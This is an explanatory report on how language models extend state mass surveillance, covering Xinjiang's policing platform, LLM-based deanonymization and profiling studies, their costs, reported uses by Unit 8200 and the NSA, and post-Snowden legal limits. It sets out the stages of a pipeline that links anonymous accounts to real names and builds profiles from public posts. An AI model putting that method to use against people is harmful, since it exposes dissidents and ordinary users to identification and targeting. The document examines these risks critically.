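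Researchers could also infer traits that had no obvious connection to the data. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of more than 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes and answered questionnaires. The researchers reduced the table of people and likes to 100 numbers per person. They fitted statistical models to predict traits from those numbers, then tested the models on people whose data had not been used to fit them. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was gay 88 percent of the time. It distinguished a Democrat from a Republican 85 percent of the time, and a Black user from a white user 95 percent of the time.

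Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked anything explicitly connected with being gay, so the models mostly relied on weak hints from many ordinary pages. The study measured how well the models could tell which of two people was gay, which is much easier than finding a small minority in a population. If a government used the same model to list gay men, it would run into the base-rate problem, and many of the men on its list would be straight but might be harmed anyway.

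### Xinjiang's policing platform

By 2017, Chinese officials in Xinjiang, a northwestern region home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities, were using many of these techniques together to decide whom to detain. Their system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), combines police and government files with data from checkpoints, cameras and phone inspections, and with what officials learn on home visits.

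Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used with the platform and reverse-engineered it with help from Cure53, a German security company. Its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes screens for entering a person's height, blood type and religious practices. The app also prompted officials to investigate people for conduct that was often legal, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad too long or driving a car registered to somebody else. It treated the use of WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic, as suspicious. Much of this was done by applying simple rules to combined records and did not require advanced AI.

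In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked government documents. According to one bulletin, in one week of June 2017 the platform produced the names of 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

The Chinese government said that it was fighting terrorism after several deadly attacks, and that the camps were vocational training centers. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated. Specialists who examined them thought they were genuine, and the app and former detainees' accounts were consistent with them. No published document gives the platform's error rate, though it is hard to say what counts as an error when officials treat lawful behavior as a reason for suspicion.

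Officials investigated the people the platform flagged and made the final decisions, but this review gave little protection because their instructions favored detention. One bulletin told officials to send people to the camps if they could not rule out suspicion. A person in Xinjiang could be detained for years because of a rule about electricity use, whereas someone whom SKYNET flagged in error might never have noticed.

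### Structured data and scarce readers

All these methods depended on structured data, meaning information already in labeled fields, or on people who could read and listen. Contact chaining needed a column of callers and a column of the numbers they called. SKYNET needed times and cell towers, and the Netflix researchers needed titles, ratings and dates. In Xinjiang, officials gathered much of the platform's data by visiting people and typing their answers into forms.

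Emails and phone calls also have a structured part, the metadata, so analysts started there. They could search the rest by keyword, but these searches matched words regardless of meaning. A search for "detonator" would return a mining engineer's invoice and miss two plotters who called their attack a wedding. Older language software could also translate text roughly, pick out names or sort documents by topic. It usually needed many labeled examples for each new task, and somebody still had to read the documents it selected.

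NSA's *Dealing With a 'Tsunami' of Intercept* (2006) says analysts had been "drowning in a tsunami of intercept" for two reasons: the agency could not send back everything it found at its collection sites, and it had very few search queries that described exactly the messages it wanted. The article predicts that the volume will grow "almost beyond imagination".

Picone (2006), in *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)*, hoped that a single NSA analyst would be able to sort through millions of recordings a day, so the agency could collect far more without hiring more people. In the long term, he wanted analysts to be able to ask "Where is the mayor of Baghdad?" and get an answer in English, with links to the supporting intercepts. Three years later, the best system in the British test still got fewer than half the words right.

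## What language models add: reading free text at scale

Language models have made it practical to ask a question in ordinary words and get an answer drawn from intercepted conversations, as Picone wanted the NSA's analysts to be able to do. Anyone can buy access to these models, so academic researchers have measured some of what they can do. The public knows much less about how intelligence agencies use them.

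### Surveillance and spying

Bruce Schneier thinks the main obstacle to reading everybody's messages was a shortage of people to read them. In a December 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, he imagines giving a private detective two jobs. A detective hired to put a man under surveillance reports where he went, whom he talked to and what he bought, while one hired to spy on him hides a microphone in his home and reports what he said.

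The internet made surveillance cheap because phones, payment cards and apps automatically record people's movements, contacts and purchases. Spying still required human labor. Police could tap a phone, but an officer had to listen to the calls and work out what they meant. In *AI and Spying*, a later version for a law journal, Schneier wrote that mass spying "has always been limited by the need for human labor". He expects language models to remove that limit because they can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. An agency with stored recordings could ask who had discussed a subject in the past month, or whether someone had told a suspect to do what he did.

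Schneier uses "surveillance" more narrowly than the usual term "mass surveillance," which includes recording a whole country's phone calls, as the NSA did in the Bahamas. In his terms, that program gathered the raw material for mass spying, but analysts could have listened to only a tiny share of the calls.

The history of the programs mostly supports his claim about labor. Gerhard Schmid listed staff numbers among ECHELON's limits in 2001, and Thomas Drake recalled that the NSA did not have enough people to listen. But agencies also needed access to the cables, space to store what they took and sometimes a court's permission. Encryption now hides the content of many messages from anyone who taps a cable, and a language model cannot read a message that the agency cannot decrypt. The line between surveillance and spying was also less sharp than in the example of the detective. The Stanford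 researchers worked out a volunteer's heart condition using only a list of phone calls.

Schneier concedes that the software misses important things and gets others wrong, but he says that people do too, and that software improves quickly and can run in millions of copies. He does not discuss the risk that copies of one model will tend to misread the same slang in the same way, whereas human analysts make different mistakes and may correct one another.

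Schneier expects companies to spy as well. Google once used the content of Gmail messages to choose advertisements but later stopped, and he thinks this was almost certainly because advertisers learned so little from keywords. Software that can identify what people are worried about would be worth more to advertisers.

### From keywords to questions

Newer systems can search by meaning instead of by keyword. They convert each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When an analyst types a question, the software converts it too and retrieves the messages whose embeddings are most similar. A language model then reads those messages and writes an answer, ideally with links to the ones it used. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

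A language model that reads the whole exchange between the two plotters who call their attack a wedding may detect that they mention a rented van and a lookout but no bride. It may also mistakenly flag messages about a real wedding if the two families dislike each other. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) gives a more political example: if an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, a model can point to someone whose messages never contain the word "protest". The model can also use slang, place names and allusions it learned in training to interpret a message that older software could only have read in isolation.

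Language models could protect some innocent people by reading their messages. SKYNET gave the journalist Ahmad Zaidan a high score because he traveled like a courier. A model with access to his messages might have recognized that he was a reporter, but only by reading his conversations with his sources.

Just Security also gives reasons to distrust the answers. Language models sometimes invent facts and may answer the same question differently on different days. Predictions about people are especially hard to check. If a model flags a man as a likely attacker and he never attacks anyone, officials cannot tell whether the model was wrong or something changed his mind.

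American intelligence standards also require analysts to show the source of each claim in a finished report. Just Security doubts that language models can meet this requirement, because their statements come from statistical patterns across all their training text. The objection is strong against a model that answers from memory but weaker against one that retrieves intercepted messages and links to them, since an analyst can open the links. Opening them still takes time, and they do not show which relevant messages the search missed.

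### Inferring facts from ordinary posts

Robin Staab and three colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could use people's online posts to infer where they lived, what they did for work and how much they earned. In one example, someone complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", mentions the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can conclude that the writer is probably a woman in her late forties living in Melbourne, because hook turns are a peculiarity of that city's traffic rules, 34D is a bra size, and the series first aired in 1990.

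A patient detective could have reached the same conclusion, but the researchers argued that the model did so far more cheaply. Later systems combined several models to do the same work, and one from 2025 inferred sensitive attributes with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. Its developers still had to search LinkedIn by hand to match the attributes to a name.

### Linking anonymous accounts to names

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues automated that last step in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Most of them worked at ETH Zurich, and one worked at the AI company Anthropic.

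The researchers' main test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers used a language model to summarize each person's posts and remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. They then gave the summary to an AI agent, a language model that can carry out a series of steps such as web searches by itself, and asked it to find the person.

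The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, a recall of 67 percent. It gave a wrong name for 25 and usually gave no name for the rest. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn | 338 | 226 | 25 |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 |
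| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 | 1 |
| Scientists in partly redacted interviews | 33 | probably 9 | probably 2 |

The people discussing software careers were harder to find because many of their posts could have come from any programmer. The scientists had talked to an AI interviewer about their work, and Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some details. The researchers already knew the identities of everyone in the table except the scientists, so they had to judge those matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

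The agent relied on a commercial search engine, which made it hard to tell how much of its success came from the language model. The team therefore built a second system with separate stages. They tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

1. Extract: a language model reads a user's posts and writes a short profile that covers things like the person's job, city and interests.
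2. Search: the software converts the profiles into embeddings and finds the 100 Hacker News accounts closest to a given LinkedIn profile.
3. Reason: a language model compares those accounts and picks the best match, or none. A more capable model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the system gives each match a confidence score, and the researchers accept only matches above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer names and fewer mistakes.

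They compared this with an adapted version of the method Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used on Netflix ratings. The table shows the share of the 987 people each method found when the researchers set the threshold so that 90 or 99 percent of accepted matches were correct.

| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
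| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage helps most when high precision is required. Embeddings produce good shortlists but often don't rank the right person first. A language model can detect that two profiles share an unusual combination of details, or that they contradict each other.

The gap is large partly because the older method was designed for tables of ratings and suited this task badly. It compared people by 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers, which a language model had to extract from the Hacker News posts. Lermen and colleagues made a fairer comparison with 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community. They treated each person's posts in the largest film community and in the smaller ones as if they came from different accounts. Both methods received the same lists of films,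 estimated ratings and dates. At 99 percent precision, the new method matched 2.8 percent of the users, while the older one matched none.

That is a real improvement, but it left nearly everyone unidentified. The new method worked much better on people who wrote more. At 90 percent precision, it found 3 percent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

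Another test resembled someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one. The team split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, a year apart, and tried to match 5,000 earlier sets against 10,000 later ones. At 99 percent precision, the full system matched about a third.

### Why the success rates are probably too high

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had already disclosed their identity on the site. The researchers removed the link, but people who publish their LinkedIn page may also write more freely about their jobs and cities than someone who is trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. The rates of 67 and 45.1 percent should not be applied to whistleblowers or dissidents, who have reasons to be careful.

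The models might also have seen some of the posts during training. The researchers think this cannot fully explain the results, because the results improved when the models spent longer reasoning. Their paper also cites a 2024 study in which even the best language models had trouble identifying people in anonymized court decisions. But the researchers' own tests used commercial models from 2025, and developers have since released better ones.

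The share of people the four-stage system finds falls slowly as the number of candidate accounts grows. It found 68 percent of people at 90 percent precision with 1,000 candidates, and 55 percent with 89,000. The team extrapolated from this trend to estimate that it would find about 45 percent among a million candidates, more than ten times the largest number they tested.

The researchers argue that their low error rates should carry over to ordinary users even if the success rates do not, because a cautious system will not name someone who has revealed little. This is plausible as long as the right person is among the candidates, but the Hacker News tests only covered cases where that was true.

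### When most people have no match

Suppose police collect 1,000 anonymous accounts used to criticize a mayor and want to know which ones belong to city employees. Only 100 do. Assume that the software correctly names those 100 people at the same rate as the agent named the Hacker News users, and that it gives a wrong name for 25 of every 338 accounts, whether or not they belong to employees.

It will correctly name about 67 of the 100 employees (100 × 226/338) and attach a wrong name to about 74 of the 1,000 accounts (1,000 × 25/338). The precision of the resulting list of 141 names is 47.5 percent, down from 90 percent, although the software is no worse than before.

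| Accounts with a true match, out of 1,000 | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 | 74 | 90% |
| 500 | 334 | 74 | 82% |
| 100 | 67 | 74 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 7 | 74 | 8% |

This is the base-rate problem that affected SKYNET. Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for it. Let π be the share of accounts that have a true match. Let TPR be the share of those accounts that the system names correctly, and FMR the share of them that it names wrongly. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match to which the system gives a name anyway. Then:

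precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

The example uses 25/338 for both FMR and FPIR. The true FPIR could be lower, because a good system may give no name when no candidate matches well enough. It could also be higher, because there is never a correct candidate to outrank the wrong ones. The main Hacker News test can't show whether it is lower or higher.

The researchers examined the problem on Reddit by adding 5,000 users who had no match. They estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9 percent of those users with 90 percent precision by accepting only its most confident matches.

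That estimate is uncertain because the team tested only 5,000 people without a match. Matches are so rare that, to reach 90 percent precision, the system could wrongly name only about one in a million such people. The result must therefore depend on a threshold at which the system happened to name none of the 5,000. Zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06 percent, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of the names would be right.

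As with SKYNET, the harm depends on how officials use the list. If the mayor dismisses everyone on it, more than half of the people dismissed will have been wrongly identified.

### Profiles of people whose names are known

Governments often know people's names and want to know more about them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model could find out from public sources. They recruited 30 researchers who had recently published at a computer science conference, and gave their program only each person's name and main affiliation.

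In each round, the program searched the web, discarded results that seemed to concern someone else, extracted facts from the rest and used them to choose its next searches. It also replaced old facts when it found newer ones. After each round, it looked for conclusions it could draw by combining several sources.

With one of the commercial models, it found an average of 96 facts per person, 93 percent of them correct. Human experts found 15, all correct. Language models without web access produced almost no correct facts, so the information came from searching rather than memorization.

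Computer scientists leave an unusual amount of material online, so the team repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. The program found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of them. One volunteer had posted about cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. The program inferred the person's weekly commute, the location of the family home and the person's approximate wealth. No single post revealed all this, and the volunteer was shocked that the inferences were right.

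The study shows that the work no longer requires a skilled investigator. Sixty people are too few to show how exposed the general population is, though, and Chen and colleagues describe their results as closer to an upper bound.

### What a million profiles would cost

In the same study, the human experts spent about 18 minutes on each person, and the program took about 21 minutes in the version that the researchers priced at under $3. The abstract's figure of under ten minutes applies only to runs with other models.

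This estimate assumes that an investigator costs an illustrative $50 an hour, including overheads, that investigators don't get faster with practice, and that a million people would be as easy to research as the 30 computer scientists.

| | Language model | Human investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 21 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Cost per person | $3 | $15.20 |
| Cost of a million profiles | $3 million | $15.2 million |
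| Correct facts per person | about 89 | about 15 |
| Wrong facts per person | about 7 | none |

The model is about five times cheaper than human readers, a smaller gap than talk of profiling "for pennies" might suggest. The human work would take 304,000 hours, or a year's work for about 150 people, which a large police agency could afford. The gap widens for harder work. Lermen and colleagues think that a person could take hours to identify one of their anonymous users. At three hours each, identifying a million users would cost $150 million, compared with $1 million to $4 million for their agent.

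The gap also widens when measured per correct fact, which costs about 3 cents with the model and about a dollar with a person. But a million of the model's profiles would contain nearly seven million false statements, with nothing to mark them as false.

A thousand copies of the program could start tomorrow and finish the million profiles in about 15 days. The agency would have to recruit and train a thousand investigators, who would then need 38 working days. Any of them might refuse the work or describe it to a journalist.

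Reading messages that an agency already holds is far cheaper than profiling, because the model does not have to search the web. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Chen and colleagues used a price of about 63 cents per million input tokens. At that price, a model could read a million 300-word emails, each about 400 tokens long, for about $250, plus a small charge for its answers. People who took one minute per email would need almost 17,000 hours, which would cost about $830,000 at the same wage.

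Schneier's argument is strongest here, where the difference is more than three thousandfold. An agency with secret data would probably have to run the model on its own computers, so its costs would differ, but hardly by a factor of three thousand.

Human labor still adds to the cost. If the model flags 1 percent of the emails and an analyst spends a minute on each, checking them costs about $8,300, more than thirty times as much as having the model read all the emails. An agency that wants to save money therefore has a reason to skip the checks.

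### What states are known to do

There is much less evidence about how the models are actually used than about what they can do. In the table, "confirmed" means an official body or a company with direct knowledge has said so on the record. "Reported" means journalists rely mainly on unnamed sources. "Inferred" means someone has reasoned from indirect evidence. No public source confirms that any state runs a large language model over the intercepted messages of a whole population.

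| Country | Use | Grade | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations | Reported | Whether the army has deployed it |
| Israel | Smaller language models that translate and sort intercepted conversations | Reported | How accurate they are |
| New Zealand | AI that sorts large or unstructured data for analysts | Confirmed | Whether it includes language models |
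| United States | AI at the NSA, with plans to sort much more data | Confirmed | Whether language models read intercepted messages |
| Britain | AI that summarizes, translates and profiles | Inferred | Which data it processes |
| China | People using ChatGPT to plan or promote monitoring tools | Confirmed | Whether the state uses the tools |

### Unit 8200's language model

The most detailed account concerns Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, part of a March 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, says the unit was training a large language model on millions of intercepted conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project. One said the unit had obtained about 100 billion words of Arabic for the training, partly through surveillance.

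Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who described himself as the project's leader, had already discussed it at a public conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said the aim was to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever had. His public account is stronger evidence than anonymous sources alone, though the army has not confirmed the details. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the army had used it.

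According to Sayedoff, commercial models handled formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects, and OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, reservists who worked on language models at technology companies joined the project. Ori Goshen, who runs the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had taken part.

The project gave the unit a new reason to collect ordinary conversation. One source gave the example of somebody phoning to say they are waiting outside a school. An analyst would have no use for the call and a keyword system could discard it, but a developer who needs billions of words can use it to help teach a model how people speak.

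+972 Magazine also reports that the unit was already using smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and find people who expressed anger at the occupation. Army commanders in the West Bank could therefore read intercepted conversations without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's translators. The sources said this had helped increase the number of arrests, and one said that a commander might simply want 100 arrests a month in his area. If this is accurate, the shortage of translators had been limiting arrests, much as one would expect from Schneier's argument. The sources gave no arrest figures that outsiders could use to test the claim.

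The Israeli military did not answer specific questions but said that professionals oversaw its use of technology through a rigorous process meant to make intelligence as accurate as possible. Goshen argued that a model could find facts scattered across many sources, such as whether two people had ever met, but warned that its answers often made no sense. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, thought such tools might detect threats that people would miss, though she also expected mistakes, some serious.

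In September 2025 Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to some of its services. The unit had broken the company's terms by storing a vast collection of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, according to The Guardian's account in *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Microsoft's decision supports the reports of mass collection, but it does not show that a language model processed the calls.

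### New Zealand, the United States and Britain

New Zealand has the clearest official account. Brendan Horsley, the Inspector-General who oversees its two intelligence agencies, had access to classified information when he reviewed their use of AI. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026) found that they used it for tasks such as sorting large, complex or unstructured data before analysts examined it. Neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. He judged that the agencies had been cautious, though their records did not always describe the risks well. His public summary refers only to "AI", which could mean language models or older software.

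American officials have been similarly general. In September 2026 David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He said volume had always been a problem. He was mainly describing plans, and he expected analysts to need much less time for some work that now takes days or weeks.

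The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency had used various forms of AI for many years. He promised that people would always "double-, triple-check" what the models produced, ExecutiveGov reported. At a minute per message, keeping that promise takes much more staff time if the agency sorts far more data than before. People may also check the output badly. +972 Magazine had earlier reported that Israeli soldiers treated the output of Lavender, a program that listed suspected militants for bombing, as if it were a human decision, although the program was known to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

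Neither official said that language models read messages collected under Section 702 or Executive Order 12333. Just Security notes that if the FISA court has considered the question, its analysis remains classified. It is reasonable to suspect that the NSA uses the models this way, since it has the data, the need and an interest in the newest models, but this is an inference. The documented American uses of language models on free text are more modest, such as ICE's tool for summarizing tips from the public.

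The main source for Britain is *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which the London campaign group Privacy International published on November 3, 2026. It says that intelligence agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the software can "likely" analyze people's attitudes, map their relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. The group compares the change to the 1990s, when the public adopted the unencrypted internet and gave agencies a great deal to intercept.

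These findings come from leaked documents, procurement notices and official statements. In a longer report released the same day, Privacy International acknowledges that it also made assumptions based on what other countries do and what AI tools can do. Most of the list is therefore an informed guess about British practice, but part of it has firmer support. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said publicly that their agencies used AI to summarize and to find important information in large amounts of data. They did not say whether the data included intercepted messages.

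### Chinese cases in OpenAI's reports

AI companies can see some attempts to misuse their products, and OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned. In February 2025 it described a group promoting a tool for monitoring social media. The tool's creators claimed it had sent reports about protests to the Chinese security services, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the group had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material.

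OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes two more users. One, who may have been in China, wanted help planning a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan sites such as Facebook, Reddit and TikTok for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other, who probably had links to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (June 2026) reported that the company had banned more accounts, probably from China, that had received help designing systems to monitor social media.

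OpenAI can confirm what these people typed into its product. It could not verify that any Chinese agency had used the probe, and it said that the user had not monitored social media with ChatGPT itself. A sales pitch may also exaggerate what a tool does and who has bought it. The cases show people using a language model for office work on surveillance projects, not to read a population's messages. An agency that read messages with a model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

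## Legal and technical limits after 2013, and how language models strain them

Courts, lawmakers and engineers responded to Snowden's disclosures. The limits on an agency that wants to run a language model over intercepted communications come mostly from those responses and from older American rules on handling citizens' messages. Nearly all the legal rules are based on the assumption that a person types a search and reads the results.

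### The end of the phone-records program

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so the court order that The Guardian published in June 2013 proved that the government was collecting the group's call records. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* had lost for lack of such proof. The ACLU sued within a week. In May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The judges reasoned that the government's reading of "relevant" would let it collect any records in bulk, including financial and medical ones. They did not decide whether the program also violated the Fourth Amendment.

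Less than four weeks later, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. The act ended the program and required agencies to name something specific, such as a person, account or device, when they demanded records under several related laws, so they could not restart bulk collection under a different one. The FISA court could now hear from outside experts as well as the government's lawyers, and the government had to review the court's important opinions for publication. A federal court later weakened the publication requirement, as Mackey (2019) reported in *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*. Congress left Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 unchanged, so PRISM, upstream collection and the tapping of cables abroad could continue.

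### Data transfers from Europe

European law generally lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data will be adequately protected there. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that PRISM showed Facebook's transfers to the United States did not meet this standard. In October 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that more than 4,000 companies had relied on for such transfers. The court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's messages violates the core of the right to privacy.

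The European Union and the United States negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, but the court struck that down too in July 2020. It found that Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent body with real power to hear their complaints.

President Joe Biden tried to meet both objections in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. The order requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and lists twelve purposes that can justify it and four that cannot. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it also set up a binding process through which people in approved countries can seek a remedy. The European Commission relied on this order when it approved the current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged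 the framework, but the EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025, and he appealed. The framework remains fragile because any president can revoke the order it depends on.

### Britain's bulk powers

In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that the law behind Tempora, Britain's bulk interception program, had violated the right to privacy. No independent body had approved the warrants, applications did not list the kinds of selectors that analysts would use, and selectors tied to a particular person needed no special approval. But the judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has strong safeguards at every stage.

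The judgment treats bulk interception as a series of increasingly intrusive stages, from the initial storage of messages, through automatic searching, to reading by an analyst. A language model is hard to place in this series because it runs automatically, like a search for selectors, but also interprets what people wrote, like an analyst. If judges counted it as automatic searching, a state could use one to interpret everybody's messages under the lighter safeguards of an early stage.

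By 2021 Britain had already replaced the old law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The act openly set out the agencies' bulk powers and added a "double lock", under which a senior judge must approve a minister's warrant. It also let the government order internet providers to keep, for up to a year, records of the services each customer connects to. The act gave much of the surveillance Snowden had exposed a clearer legal basis and more supervision.

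A 2024 amendment loosened the rules for bulk personal datasets, which are collections of records mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The agencies can now use a lighter procedure if people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy in the data. A judge still approves each category of dataset, but an agency can then add datasets in that category on its own authority. Officials argued that the old procedure was disproportionate for public material and made it harder to train machine-learning software.

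Part of the test is whether people made the data public themselves. That works for a published directory but less well for years of somebody's posts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a program combined a volunteer's public posts and worked out where the person's family lived. More generally, Privacy International found that when the British government does regulate AI, it still exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules.

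### Encryption

Engineers could act without waiting for a court. In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. It uses "attack" in a technical sense that ignores motive, so designers should guard against an intelligence agency much as they would against a criminal. The aim was to make monitoring everybody more expensive, so that agencies would have to choose their targets, and the document did not promise to stop surveillance.

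Google had already begun encrypting the data center links that MUSCULAR tapped. At the end of 2015, fewer than 40 percent of pages loaded in the Firefox browser came over an encrypted connection. By early 2020 the share was about 80 percent, partly because the nonprofit Let's Encrypt gave websites the necessary certificates for free.

This kind of encryption stops someone who taps a cable from reading the data, but the company at the other end can still read it and hand it over, so it does little against PRISM. End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp extended to a billion users in 2016, lets only the people in a conversation read it. When a grand jury demanded records from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, the company could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Apple, by contrast,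 says a FISA order can require it to hand over data such as photos, email and device backups.

Language models strain encryption less than any of the legal limits, because they cannot read encrypted messages. Messages are still vulnerable wherever their text is readable. For example, an AI feature that summarizes messages on a company's servers needs the unencrypted text. Governments also demand access to encrypted data. In early 2025 the British government reportedly used the 2016 act to order Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers.

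### Minimization

Agencies can read much of what they collect, so Americans also depend on minimization, the rules limiting how long agencies keep, how they search and how they share information about US residents. The FISA court approves these rules for Section 702 every year. The executive branch writes its own for Executive Order 12333. Both sets work mainly through three rules, which apply as follows to the woman in Ohio who emailed John Target about an apartment:

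- Retention: the agency can keep her email beyond the usual five years if, for instance, it contains foreign intelligence.
- Masking: a report replaces her name with "a U.S. person". If another agency asks for the name, officials record the request and the decision.
- Querying: an official who wants to search for her by name, email address or phone number must expect to find foreign intelligence. The official needs a specific factual reason for expecting this, and must design the search to avoid retrieving unrelated material.

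These protections have large exceptions. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 American identities to other agencies that had asked for them, up from 12,873 in 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers and critical infrastructure, in which many of the identities may have belonged to potential victims.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

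The querying rule has caused the most trouble, mainly at the FBI. The bureau receives messages from only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, but it can use them in investigations inside the United States. *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports that in March 2017 the bureau ran more than 70,000 searches connected with security checks on people who needed access to its buildings. The FISA court later called the bureau's violations "persistent and widespread". An opinion the government released in 2023 described improper searches for people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate.

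Part of the problem was the software, which until 2021 included the Section 702 data whenever an FBI employee searched several databases at once, unless the employee excluded it. The FBI reversed that default and later required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for searches using many names at once. In 2024 Congress made these changes law, required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, and ordered the Justice Department to audit every such search. It also banned most searches that only look for evidence of a crime.

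| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The figures count unique search terms, such as a name or an email address, so one American can account for several. The FBI's annual figures run from December to November. In April 2026 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that 98.66 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans in the first year of the new law had followed the rules, and concluded that the reforms seemed to be working.

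They were less sure the whole decline was good news. Justice Department officials thought some employees avoided legitimate searches because of the paperwork or the fear of punishment for a mistake. There were also anecdotal reports of employees reading through the data by hand instead of searching it. Searches for sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and better knowledge of the rules but had not studied the reasons.

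The figures also omit searches made with a "participants filter", which an FBI system had from 2014. The filter listed the people who had been in contact with a target, and an employee could choose one of them to see that person's messages. The Justice Department noticed the tool in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use was a separate search. By then nobody could establish how often employees had used it.

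The Brennan Center says the FBI had been systematically violating the 2024 law. The oversight board's staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always showed part of what an earlier search had already retrieved. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog sympathetic to the program, said the staff's account demystified the dispute. The staff's point is reasonable if the earlier search was proper. But reading one American's messages is a more personal intrusion than retrieving them in a long list of results, and because records are missing, nobody can check whom employees chose.

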